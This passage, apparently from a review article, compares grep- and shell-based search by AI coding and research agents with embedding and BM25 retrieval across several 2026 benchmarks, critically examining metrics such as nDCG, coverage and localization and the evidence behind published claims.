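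Training can also go wrong when a model runs out of turns. In an early training run, CodeScout's 14-billion-parameter model collapsed late in the run because it used up its turns without submitting an answer. Sutawika and colleagues fixed this with a bonus for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum. A model that finishes in three turns gets no bonus, so the fix encourages it to answer within the limit but gives it no incentive to finish sooner.

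### How much the main agent gains

Sutawika and colleagues gave CodeScout's results to agents that had to fix the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They also tested the agents with the exact locations that the accepted fix changed:

| Main agent | No help | CodeScout's locations | Correct locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.4% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.2% | 46.0% | 52.0% |

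The stronger agent fixed only four more bugs with CodeScout's help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even when given the correct locations, it failed on almost half the tasks. Better search can therefore prevent only some of the failures, and most of the rest probably come from writing the fix.

*CodeGrep* reports a similar result for another agent, which solved 27.0% of the same tasks with the subagent's help and 25.8% without it, a difference of six tasks. The reduction in token use was clearer, at 15% on the 96 tasks that the agent solved both with and without help.

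The paper argues that a subagent starts to save tokens once its precision passes a threshold between 0.45 and 0.68. Its own results fit this claim poorly, since an earlier version of CodeGrep with a precision of 0.641 saved 0.6% of tokens, while an embedding retriever with a precision of 0.445 saved 7%.

Zhang and colleagues tested FastContext with three main agents on three benchmarks. Their headline figures are up to 5.5 points more tasks solved and up to 60% fewer tokens. Both come from runs in which GPT-5.4 delegated the search to another copy of itself. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the search its own context window, which needs no training. The token figure also excludes the tokens used by the copy.

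Training mainly makes the subagent cheaper. With GPT-5.4 as the main agent, adding a trained four-billion-parameter searcher raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 46.0% to 48.5%, compared with 51.5% when a copy of GPT-5.4 did the searching. On the multilingual bug reports, the main agent scored slightly higher with the small searcher (74.7%) than with the copy (73.3%). The small searcher was trained first on 2,954 examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then with reinforcement learning on 400 prompts. Reinforcement learning raised the main agent's score in eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark and left the other unchanged. Most of these gains were small, but their consistency suggests that even this short stage of training helped.

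## Measures and benchmarks for search behaviour

Final-answer accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent searches. An agent can answer correctly from memory without finding any evidence, or find all the evidence and misread it.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) shows how much familiarity with a repository can help on SWE-bench Verified. It changes how each repository looks at the start of the test without changing what the code does. This lowered the share of bugs that models fixed on the first attempt by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The agents also took more actions on the altered repositories, and about 82% to 84% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository and locating code. The agents had apparently relied on names and layouts they already knew, although the altered code may also have been harder to search.

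Misreading evidence is at least as common a problem as failing to find it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits 16,758 coding-agent trajectories into search, read and edit stages. Among capable models using SWE-agent or OpenHands, 60% to 69% of failed runs had reached the right code. Document search shows the same pattern. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Li and colleagues found 176 BrowseComp-Plus questions that the shell agent answered and an agent with an embedding retriever missed. The retriever had returned all the gold documents for 59 of those questions, some for 83 and none for 34.

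### Precision, recall and F1

GrepSeek's reward calculates precision, recall and F1 over words, but the same measures can be calculated over files or lines. Precision is then the share of returned files or lines that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant ones that the agent returned.

Suppose the relevant code is lines 101 to 140 of `parser.py`, and an agent returns lines 121 to 220:

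| Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Lines | 20 of 100 | 20 of 40 | 0.29 |

An agent can get a perfect score for finding files but miss half of the code it needs. The scores for files and for code both depend on the labels, so an agent's precision falls if it finds a useful file that nobody labelled.

### Ranked lists and cost

nDCG@10 scores the order of the first ten results. If each result is simply relevant or irrelevant, a relevant one in position i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) to the total. First place is worth 1, second place 0.63 and fourth place 0.43. The score is this total divided by the highest total possible for that question.

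If two documents are relevant and the agent ranks them first and fourth, it scores 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88. If it returns only the first, it scores 0.61. Li and colleagues warn the agent in their prompt that nDCG penalizes irrelevant documents, but it penalizes only those ranked above a relevant one. Adding doubtful documents to the end of the list does not lower the score, so a high nDCG@10 does not mean that the agent ended its list in the right place.

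Cost per solved task is the total cost of all runs, including the failures, divided by the number of correct answers. The last column below is calculated from Li and colleagues' results with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions:

| Search tools | Cost per question | Correct | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grep and file reader | $0.036 | 61 | $0.058 |
| Embedding retriever | $0.050 | 45 | $0.111 |
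| Full shell | $0.102 | 73 | $0.140 |
| BM25 retriever | $0.053 | 32 | $0.165 |

The full shell answered the most questions, but grep with a file reader was much cheaper per correct answer. Switching to the full shell gave 12 more correct answers at about $0.56 each. These figures cover only the agent's own costs, not the cost of building and running an index.

### Coverage and localization

Li and colleagues designed two measures for comparing shell search with a retriever. Coverage measures whether the gold documents appear in the trajectory. Let D be the set of gold documents for a question and M the set of those that appear. There are three versions:

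- **Any** is 1 if M contains at least one document, and 0 otherwise.
- **Mean** is |M| / |D|, the share of gold documents that appear.
- **All** is 1 if M contains every gold document, and 0 otherwise.

A file name in a command's output is enough for a document to count, even if the agent never opens the file.

Localization measures how small a piece of a gold document the agent isolated. The evaluator divides text into segments with a fixed number of characters and rounds up. If a snippet has a segments and the whole document has b, the snippet scores

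max(1 − log a / log b, 0).

For a document of 50 segments, the scores are:

| Text the agent saw | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 segment | 1 − log 1 / log 50 | 1 |
| 10 segments | 1 − log 10 / log 50 | 0.41 |
| All 50 segments | 1 − log 50 / log 50 | 0 |

The evaluator keeps the best score for each gold document in the trajectory, then averages these scores over the documents in M, so gold documents that the agent never found do not lower the average.

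Localization scores are only comparable if they are computed with the same segment length. For example, a 200-character line from a 10,000-character document scores 1 with 200-character segments but 0.63 with 20-character segments.

Li and colleagues applied both measures to GPT-5.4 nano on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions:

| Measure (out of 100) | BM25 | Embeddings | Full shell |
|---|---|---|---|
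| Coverage, any | 63.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Coverage, mean | 42.8 | 56.7 | 28.0 |
| Coverage, all | 17.0 | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| Localization | 23.5 | 21.7 | 48.4 |
| Accuracy | 32 | 45 | 73 |

The shell agent found half the share of gold documents that the embedding agent did, but it answered 28 more questions correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the shell agent made better use of the documents it reached. This is plausible, because one gold document is often enough to answer a BrowseComp-Plus question, and the two agents found at least one about equally often.

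The shell agent answered 73 questions correctly but found a gold document for only 70. At least three of its correct answers must have come from memory, from unlabelled evidence or from text that the evaluator failed to match to a gold document.

The shell's mean coverage of 28.0% may also be slightly too low. It is identical to the share of gold documents still in the model's context at the end of the same run, but the harness could clear old outputs during the run, so the figure may leave out documents that the model had retrieved earlier. The true figure is unlikely to be much higher, because the share was 26.9% in a similar run with no clearing.

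### Does localization favour grep?

The localization gap mostly reflects how the tools print text. The evaluator treats each line that grep matches as a separate snippet, but for a retriever it uses the whole preview, whose length the agent does not control. This would explain why BM25 and embeddings have almost the same localization score even though their accuracy differs by 13 points.

The evaluator is also less strict about grep's output. Text that an agent reads from a file counts as a snippet only if it overlaps with the labelled evidence, while a line printed by grep only has to come from a gold document. A search for "football" that prints a gold document's title could get full marks without showing any evidence. The shell agent also had more chances to find such a line, because it made about twice as many tool calls and only the best snippet counts.

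Ignoring the missed documents helps the shell agent further. If they counted as zero, the shell agent would score roughly 0.280 × 48.4 = 13.6 and embeddings roughly 0.567 × 21.7 = 12.3, so most of the gap would probably disappear. These are estimates, because multiplying two averages is not the same as scoring each question.

Localization measures how short a snippet is, which is a poor indicator of whether the snippet contains the evidence. Short output is still useful because it leaves more room in the context window. The measure also has some protection against inflated scores, since a very long line scores poorly and a file name with no text scores zero. One of the 2026 code benchmarks uses a more direct test, comparing the lines an agent returns with labelled lines.

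### SWE-Explore

In *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a bug report and returns the five most relevant regions of a repository, in order. Each region is a file name and a range of lines. The agent does not have to write a fix. The benchmark has 848 tasks from 203 repositories in ten programming languages, with Python making up nearly two thirds.

The labels come from other agents that solved the same task, with at least two successful runs per task. The researchers collected the lines that each agent had read, including lines printed by `cat`, `sed -n` and `grep -n`, and kept those that the runs had in common. For example, if one agent read lines 40 to 80 of `parser.py` and another read lines 60 to 100, they kept lines 60 to 80. A language model then added code that only some agents had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the results by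 hand.

They also tested whether the returned regions were enough to fix the bug. For 150 tasks, they hid the rest of the repository and had the same coding agent write every fix. The last column below averages the results with two models. All the agents that searched the code used GPT-5.4.

| Source of the regions | Labelled files found | Line precision | Line recall | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
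| BM25 | 7.9% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 64.0% | 53.0% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 59.8% | 15.4% | 48.0% |
| Codex | 64.9% | 52.3% | 19.4% | 50.3% |
| OrcaLoca | 12.9% | 29.5% | 3.3% | 45.3% |
| CoSIL | 54.4% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| The labels themselves | 92.3% | 100% | 95.3% | 59.7% |

Mini-SWE-Agent, Claude Code and Codex, which search with shell commands or similar tools, did far better than BM25. The three agents found about two thirds of the labelled files but less than a fifth of the labelled lines. The researchers conclude that low recall is the main weakness of current agents.

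OrcaLoca's results cast some doubt on this, because it found only 3.3% of the labelled lines but its regions led to almost as many fixes as Claude Code's. Much of the labelled code may therefore be unnecessary for the fix. The labelled code averages 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the accepted fixes change an average of 1.4 files. Successful agents may have read some of the same code out of habit, such as the top of a file. High recall may still help, because CoSIL, which follows the connections between functions, found 78.8% of the lines and led to about as many fixes as the labelled code did.

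SWE-Explore also uses a version of nDCG that counts only the first 500 lines. Claude Code scored 0.938 on it, while the labels themselves, used as the answer, scored 0.858. A perfect answer can rank below an incomplete one, probably because the limit leaves room for short labelled regions but not long ones.

Across the 14 sources of regions tested, this score had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of tasks solved. When the sources were ranked by each measure, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.46. The score separates agents from simple retrievers, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good agents.

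In another experiment, the coding agent saw only part of the labelled code. On easier tasks, it solved a much larger share when the visible portion increased from 50% to 75%. Above 75%, adding irrelevant code made little difference. These results may be consistent with Pan and colleagues' preference for precision, because SWE-grep's main agent could search for anything missing, whereas the agent in this test could see only the code it was given.

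### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests retrievers on three levels of code search. Level 1 consists of traditional tasks, such as matching a description to a piece of code. In level 2, the retriever has to find the code that developers changed in response to a request. In level 3, it also has to find other code, tests and documentation that would help an agent make the change. CORE-Bench is unrelated to *CORE*, the benchmark that uses BrowseComp-Plus questions.

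*CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its level 2 labels from developers' changes. For level 3, it collects what Mini-SWE-Agent opened while working on the tasks, using commands such as `cat`, `grep`, `head` and `sed`. Language models then voted on whether each piece was relevant. The level 3 labels therefore depend partly on what a shell agent found.

The table shows the size of each level and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's scores before and after the researchers trained it on code changes from other projects. Recall@100 is the percentage of all relevant pieces that appear in the first 100 results.

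| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 172,961 | 5,061 | 2,580 |
| Relevant pieces per query | 4.8 | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| nDCG@10, original model | 71.7 | 20.3 | 34.4 |
| nDCG@10, trained model | 63.0 | 32.8 | 50.2 |
| Recall@100, original model | 96.9 | 48.0 | 41.5 |
| Recall@100, trained model | 92.5 | 66.4 | 61.4 |

A model that is good at traditional code search can do much worse on real development requests. Level 3 has a higher nDCG@10 than level 2 but is not necessarily easier, because having more relevant pieces gives a retriever more chances to fill its first ten places with them. Recall is limited when a request has more relevant pieces than the list has results. One request about the gRPC networking library has 121 relevant pieces, so even a perfect list of 100 results could only reach a recall of 83%.

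CORE-Bench's results show that embeddings struggle with these requests. They don't show whether shell search would do better, because the benchmark does not score any agents that use grep.

### Agent Retrieval Bench

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, cover several moments in a programmer's work when an agent needs to find files. The benchmark has 427 cases from 25 repositories:

| Task | What the agent receives | What it should return | Cases |
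|---|---|---|---|
| code2test | A summary of a code change | The related tests | 106 |
| comment2context | A review comment and the file it concerns | Other files needed to deal with the comment | 80 |
| trace2code | The output of a failed test | The source files that caused the failure | 101 |
| edit2ripple | One edit | Other files that the edit affects | 58 |
| Abstention | A bug report with no relevant file in the repository | Nothing | 82 |

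The labels come mainly from what developers did next, such as which files they changed after a review comment. Qin and Xie stripped the queries of the correct files' names and any text from the fix, and used each repository as it was before the fix.

One trace2code case comes from Gin, a web framework written in Go. The test output includes an error that `runtimeVersion` is undefined in `debug_test.go`, and the correct file is `debug.go`. Searching for the definition of `runtimeVersion` wouldn't help, because the error means that the definition is missing, so the name of the test file is a better clue.

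Qin and Xie tested agents on the 287 cases from the first three tasks. They compared the agents' final choices with the top three files from other methods:

| Method | Cases in which it opened or listed a correct file | F1 of the files it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.334 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 0.326 |
| Agent with GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 0.311 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Not applicable | 0.125 |

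The agents chose files much more accurately than the retriever, but in 27% to 35% of cases they never reached a correct file. The F1 scores make the agents look worse than they are, because the cases have only about 1.4 correct files on average, and an agent that returns the only correct file along with two others scores 0.5.

Qin and Xie also ran a test that limited Codex to listing folders, running grep and reading files in a repository. It scored 0.328, about the same as in the other tests. A fixed script with similar access scored 0.072. The script chose up to eight words or phrases from the query, searched for each separately and returned the files with the best matches. It never changed a pattern after seeing the results, so a "grep baseline" like this shows very little about how well an agent can search with grep.

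Agents and retrievers also found different files. Codex with GPT-5.4 reached a correct file in 10.1% of cases where the top 20 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B had none, and the reverse happened in 16.7%. The comparison favours the retriever because it counts 20 results per case, while the agent's logs show only about six files or paths.

A smaller experiment suggests that agents sometimes stop too soon. On 45 cases, Codex with GPT-5.5 reached a correct file 51% of the time when Qin and Xie gave it no files at the start, and 73% of the time when they first gave it random irrelevant files. The average number of tool calls rose from 3.7 to 8.5. The irrelevant files may have prompted it to search for longer. Each condition had only one run per case, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

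Retriever results depend on the task. Across all 345 cases with something to find, Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 70% of the correct files in its top 20, and BM25 placed 45%. On trace2code, RepoMap did best, using file paths, names and references in the code. It found 84%, compared with 80% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. More than half of the trace2code cases come from Gin, so this result may not hold for other projects.

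A retriever can also score well on files and still leave a lot of work to find the relevant lines. In the three tasks with line labels, the relevant part of a file has a median length of 27 lines and makes up about 5% of the file. The best line F1 of any retriever was only 0.028. Qwen3-Embedding-8B found the most files, but three other embedding models had higher line scores.

The abstention cases test whether a system can recognise that there is nothing to find. In 50 of them, the bug report belongs to the project but the cause lies elsewhere, as with a crash in the testing tool pytest that comes from Python itself. The other 32 cases pair a bug report with the wrong repository.

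Qin and Xie tested a simple rule in which a retriever returns nothing if its best match scores below a threshold. A method based on matching words and file names rejected all 32 wrong repositories but only 34% of the 50 realistic cases. When they removed the wrong repositories and set new thresholds, the rule made every method they tested worse. They counted a case as a success if the method either correctly returned nothing or placed a correct file in the top 20. The word-matching method succeeded in 49.9% of cases when it always returned files, and in 29.4% when it could return nothing.

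Abstaining is risky with this mix of cases because only 50 of the 395 remaining cases had no correct file. A method that always answered could therefore lose at most 12.7% of the total. One embedding model correctly abstained in 94% of the realistic cases, but it also returned nothing in 62% of the cases that had an answer. Qin and Xie did not test agents on abstention, so it is unclear whether an agent with grep would be better at recognising that the answer is not in the repository.

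## Shell search compared with index-based search

A stronger model tends to do better whichever way it searches, so a useful comparison gives the same model both methods. Li and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions:

| Search tools | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 80.0% | $1,016 | $1.53 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever | 69.0% | $1,440 | $2.51 |

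The shell agent cost 29% less overall, not counting the cost of building the index. It also beat the paper's best retriever-based result, GPT-5's 71.7%. GPT-5.4 nano, a much cheaper model, scored 62.9% with the shell for $93, while o3 with the embedding retriever scored 66.0% for $740.

The Sonnet shell agent correctly answered 176 questions that the Sonnet retrieval agent missed, and the reverse happened on 76. A split this uneven would almost never happen if the methods were equally good. These counts imply a lead of 12.0 points for the shell agent, but the percentages imply 11.0, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

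### The 176 questions

Of the questions that only the shell agent answered, the retriever had returned all the gold documents for 59, some for 83 and none for 34. Li and colleagues conclude that the shell agent did better mainly because it made better use of documents. The 59 questions with all the gold documents seem to support this most directly, but other explanations for them are possible.

In BrowseComp-Plus, a document is gold only if it contains the final answer, so an agent can find every gold document and still lack the pages that show why the answer fits the question.

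The retrieval agent may also have seen only the start of each document. Li and colleagues used the official pipeline, which normally returns only a document's first 512 tokens. If they kept this limit, a document could count as found even though the agent never saw the answer further down. With an added tool for opening whole documents, the agent might have answered some of these questions.

The two Sonnet agents also ran in different harnesses. The shell agent was Claude Code, which Li and colleagues say has stronger prompting and better context handling than their own minimal harness. Some of the shell agent's 11-point lead may come from its harness.

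The shell probably accounts for a good part of it, though. Even in the minimal harness, which had only grep and a file reader, GPT-5.4 nano scored 16 points higher than it did with the embedding retriever.

### Comparisons between unequal models

The largest gaps that Li and colleagues report are much weaker evidence. On six sets of Wikipedia questions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83.0%, while the best retrieval agent, ASearcher-Local-14B, averaged 52.3%. ASearcher is an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the other retrieval agents had between 7 and 32 billion. None of the retrieval agents used Sonnet or GPT-5.4 nano, so the 30.7-point gap reflects both the search method and a far more capable model.

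A larger model also retains more facts from training. Sonnet scored 96% on TriviaQA, but Li and colleagues don't report how many of those questions it could have answered without searching. Salemi and colleagues trained the same nine-billion-parameter model once with shell search and once with index-based search. The shell version scored only about one point higher on average across seven Wikipedia benchmarks.

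Five of the six Wikipedia scores come from samples of 50 questions. At that size, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the results for single datasets are rough.

The ranking tests have a similar problem. Claude Code had an average nDCG@10 of 68.5 over six datasets, compared with 47.0 for ReasonRank-32B, the best conventional system on average. ReasonRank did unusually badly on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counter-argument. Using the best conventional system for each dataset raises the conventional average to 52.6 and reduces the gap from 21.5 points to about 16. On SciFact, the scores were nearly equal, at 75.7 and 75.5.

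### Searching past conversations

Sen and colleagues compared grep with vector search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can answer questions about its earlier conversations with a user. The questions cover things like stated facts, preferences, dates and changes over time. Each question comes with 39 to 66 conversation sessions, most of them irrelevant to it.

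The researchers tested five models in four harnesses: the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and their own harness, Chronos. Before the tests, a program extracted dated events from the conversations, and both methods searched these events as well as the original text. The vector tool also reranked its results before returning them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with inline delivery and with file delivery, where the agent had to open or search a results file.

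| Harness and model | Grep, inline | Vectors, inline | Grep, file | Vectors, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 83.6 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Chronos, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 37.1 | 32.8 |
| Chronos, GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 87.1 | 75.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 75.9 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
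| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4 | 82.8 | 79.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2 | 62.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 74.1 |
| **Average** | **83.8** | **72.5** | **72.5** | **72.4** |

Inline grep beat inline vector search in all ten pairings, by an average of 11.3 points. The smallest gap, for Claude Code with Opus, was two questions. The consistency is notable, but the pairings are not independent tests because they all used the same 116 questions.

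Grep's advantage disappeared when search results were delivered in a file. Vector search's average score stayed about the same, but grep's fell by 11 points. Codex had the largest drop with grep, from 93.1% to 55.2%, or 44 fewer correct answers. Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents struggle to find, open and use the results file.

They don't explain why grep suffered more than vector search. One possible reason is that file delivery let agents combine the two methods. In Chronos, for example, an agent could run a vector search and then grep the file of results.

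The harness mattered about as much as the search method. With inline grep, Opus scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. This 16-point gap is larger than the shell agent's lead on BrowseComp-Plus, so the difference in harnesses there may account for that lead.

#### Vector results in the grep runs

Chronos starts every run by giving the model the top 15 results of a vector search, even when the model can then search only with grep. The grep runs in Chronos, which account for half of the pairings, therefore combine grep with vector search. This does not seem to explain grep's lead when results were returned inline, which averaged 11.2 points in Chronos and 11.4 in the other harnesses. But the high grep scores in Chronos are better seen as evidence for combining the two methods than for using grep alone.

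#### Two experiments that disagree

A second experiment varied the number of irrelevant sessions. Its largest setting uses all the sessions with inline delivery, so it should roughly reproduce the first experiment. Several results are very different:

| Harness and model | Grep, first experiment | Grep, second | Vectors, first experiment | Vectors, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 76.7 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 72.4 |
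| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 55.2 | 81.9 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Chronos, Flash-Lite | 86.2 | 89.2 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 89.7 |
| Gemini CLI, Flash-Lite | 87.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

In the second experiment, vector search beat grep in five of the nine pairings that have scores for both methods. Sen and colleagues don't explain why these results differ from those of the first experiment, and their conclusion that grep won every inline comparison holds only for the first.

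The second experiment's grep scores also look unreliable. As the number of sessions increases, the scores for Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite in Chronos change by exactly the same amounts: up 0.4, up 0.8, down 5.2 and up 4.4. Separate runs of three models would be very unlikely to produce identical changes. Some of the scores, such as 89.3%, are also impossible for a single run of 116 questions marked right or wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how additional irrelevant text affects grep search.

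Even if the first experiment is sound, LongMemEval suits grep because many of its answers are exact dates, numbers or phrases. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that grep is better in general. In Chronos, with four of the five models, grep scored lowest on questions that combine several conversations. It scored much higher, from 92% to 100%, on questions about something the assistant had said.

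### What coding companies chose

Companies that make coding tools have tried both methods on real repositories, but they publish few details, and most sell a product built on the method they recommend.

*Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)* recounts a talk by Colin Flaherty, a former founding engineer at the coding-tool company Augment. His team built an agent that topped the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They tried adding embedding search but found that grep and find were enough, because the agent kept trying new searches until it found the code. The title is a little misleading, since the account contains no scores and no claim that embeddings did worse.

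Flaherty also thinks SWE-bench is an easy case for grep because its repositories are fairly small, the code contains distinctive names, and a good engineer could solve about 90% of the problems in under an hour. He considers embeddings essential for large codebases, informal text such as Slack messages, recordings, and third-party code that the model has not memorized.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Code used a local vector database, but the team removed it after finding that repeated searching was simpler and worked better. *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026) cites this account from Boris Cherny, who created the product. The team does not appear to have published the comparison.

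Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) adds practical reasons to use shell search. Nobody has to build an index, maintain it or upload it to a server, and the agent always sees the current files. An index can return a function that the team renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that the result is out of date. Cline, another coding agent, also avoids indexing, partly because code keeps changing and is often confidential.

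Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code needs some idea of where to look. If a user asks for every instance of a vague pattern in a billion lines of code, the output will fill the context window before work begins. For large projects, the company recommends a language server, a program that code editors use to find where each name is defined and used. Unlike grep, it can tell apart two functions with the same name.

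Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses both methods. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* gives the example of asking where an app handles authentication. The relevant file, `middleware/session.ts`, may never contain the word "authentication", but a search by meaning can still find it. Cursor keeps its index from going stale by updating it every five minutes, processing only the files that changed.

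According to Cursor, agents with both grep and index-based search were 12.5% more accurate at answering questions about code than agents with grep alone. This appears to be a relative gain, so an agent with 60% accuracy, for example, would rise to 67.5%. Rogut reports a gain of about 24% for Composer, Cursor's own model.

The effect on users was much smaller. ZenML's (2025) summary of Cursor's tests reports that users kept 0.3% more agent-written code overall, and 2.6% more in large codebases, when the agent had semantic search. Users made 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests when Cursor turned semantic search off. Rogut points out that many requests don't need semantic search, which would dilute its average effect.

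GitHub found a similarly small benefit. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that after GitHub added semantic search to its agent, tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality.

#### Adding semantic search to Claude Code

Rogut, who works for the search database company turbopuffer, tested Claude Code on 50 coding tasks for which people had marked the relevant code. The share of opened files that were relevant rose from 65% with the normal tools to 87% with semantic search.

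Most of that gain came from Rogut's 50-line limit on each file read, which alone raised precision to about 80%. Semantic search therefore added roughly 7 points. The normal version of Claude Code still found the largest share of the relevant files because it explored more widely.

Semantic search did better than grep when several files implemented similar behaviour under different names, as in one task that involved several database libraries. Grep did better when an early search found a useful name that the agent could then follow from file to file through import statements.

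### A fairer keyword baseline for code

Benchmarks often show embeddings far ahead of keyword search on code, which seems to conflict with the success of coding agents that use grep. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this apparent conflict in *Embeddings vs. Grep*. They gave retrievers a description of a code change and scored them on how highly they ranked the files the change edited. Their keyword method was BM25, so most of their results concern ranked keyword search, not grep itself.

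In one example, a developer's note about the Python library pandas began with "DOC" because the code did not match the documentation. BM25 matched the words "DOC" and "docs" to documentation files and ranked the correct file eighth, while embeddings ranked it first. When a language model rewrote the note to describe the faulty behaviour, BM25 ranked the correct file first and embeddings ranked it seventh.

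Much of the usual gap came from how researchers set up the test:

- **Splitting files.** Embedding models need short chunks of text, but BM25 works better on whole files. When BM25 had to use the same 1,000-character chunks, embeddings led by 0.121 to 0.191 in nDCG@10. With whole files, the lead fell to between 0.034 and 0.125.
- **Counting test files.** Embeddings rank test files highly. On the edited issue reports from SWE-bench, counting edited tests as correct answers increased the embeddings' lead from 0.034 to 0.165.

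Xue and colleagues then had a language model read each description and guess useful identifiers, file names and error terms, without seeing the answer. They added these words to the BM25 query:

| Source of the descriptions | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited SWE-bench issue reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Developers' notes from 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
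| Developers' notes from 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Developers' notes from 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

BM25 with the added words scored highest on all four sets, but its lead over embeddings was statistically significant only on the issue reports. Adding the same words to the embedding query helped much less. A grep agent does something similar when it turns a question into likely function names, which helps explain why agents can do well without embeddings. The language model may have seen these popular repositories in training, so the gain could be smaller on private code.

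Xue and colleagues also ran a coding agent on 96 tasks with different search tools, counting a task as correct if the agent edited exactly the right files. Scores differed by only about 0.04 between a shell with grep, a keyword index, an embedding index and a system that chose between the indexes. On a 30-task subset, scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the model and set-up. The choice of model clearly mattered more, although 96 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points between the search tools.

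### Searching PDFs

*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) compared shell search with vector search on PDF files. Both systems used Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. The shell agent could search repeatedly with `pdfgrep` and `rga`, a version of ripgrep that can read PDFs. The vector system searched its index only once per question and retrieved up to five chunks of 300 tokens.

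A language model scored the answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Documents | Keyword agent | Vector index | Agent's score as a share of the index's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Graham's essays | 0.581 | 0.727 | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 paper | 0.582 | 0.666 | 87.4% |
| History of AlexNet | 0.641 | 0.707 | 90.6% |
| Solana blockchain documents | 0.587 | 0.587 | 100.0% |
| Survey of language models | 0.512 | 0.515 | 99.5% |

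Subramanian and colleagues emphasize that the agent achieved over 90% of the vector system's performance. In absolute terms, it scored about 0.06 lower on average, and it didn't beat the index on any of the five collections. It did worst on the essays, which probably express the same idea in many ways. The agent answered only some of the questions in each collection, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the index's scores cover the same ones.

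The paper gives inconsistent figures for FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, but the agent scored higher than the vector index in each case. In the text, the agent averages 30.4% and the vector index 24.2%. In a table, the agent scores 32.7% over three runs and 39.6% in a fourth, for which the researchers had removed one company's reports. The agent's advantage could come from searching repeatedly, so these results don't show that keywords are better than embeddings for this kind of document.

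Shell search on PDFs also depends on how well a program converts them to text. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that conversion errors substantially weakened simple text matching. If a converter splits a word or misreads a letter, an exact search for that word will miss it.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, many of them scans of printed tables. Giving agents a better-structured converted version of the documents improved their scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. Databricks made the conversion tool it tested, so it has an interest in this result.

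### When each method works better

| Situation | Method that usually suits it |
|---|---|
| The question contains an exact name, number or error message | Shell |
| The agent has to follow a name through many files | Shell, ideally with a language server |
| The files change constantly | Shell |
| The answer depends on checking details inside long documents | Shell |
| The user describes something without knowing its name | Embedding index |
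| The text expresses the same idea in many different ways | Embedding index |
| The collection is too large to scan quickly | Either kind of index |
| Many people or agents search the same files | Either kind of index |
| The files are images, audio or video | Embedding index |

The evidence on informal text is mixed. Flaherty recommends embeddings for chat messages, but in Sen and colleagues' first experiment, inline grep did better on conversations. The type of question may explain the difference. A search for an exact date needs a literal match, but complaints about slow software may never use the word "slow".

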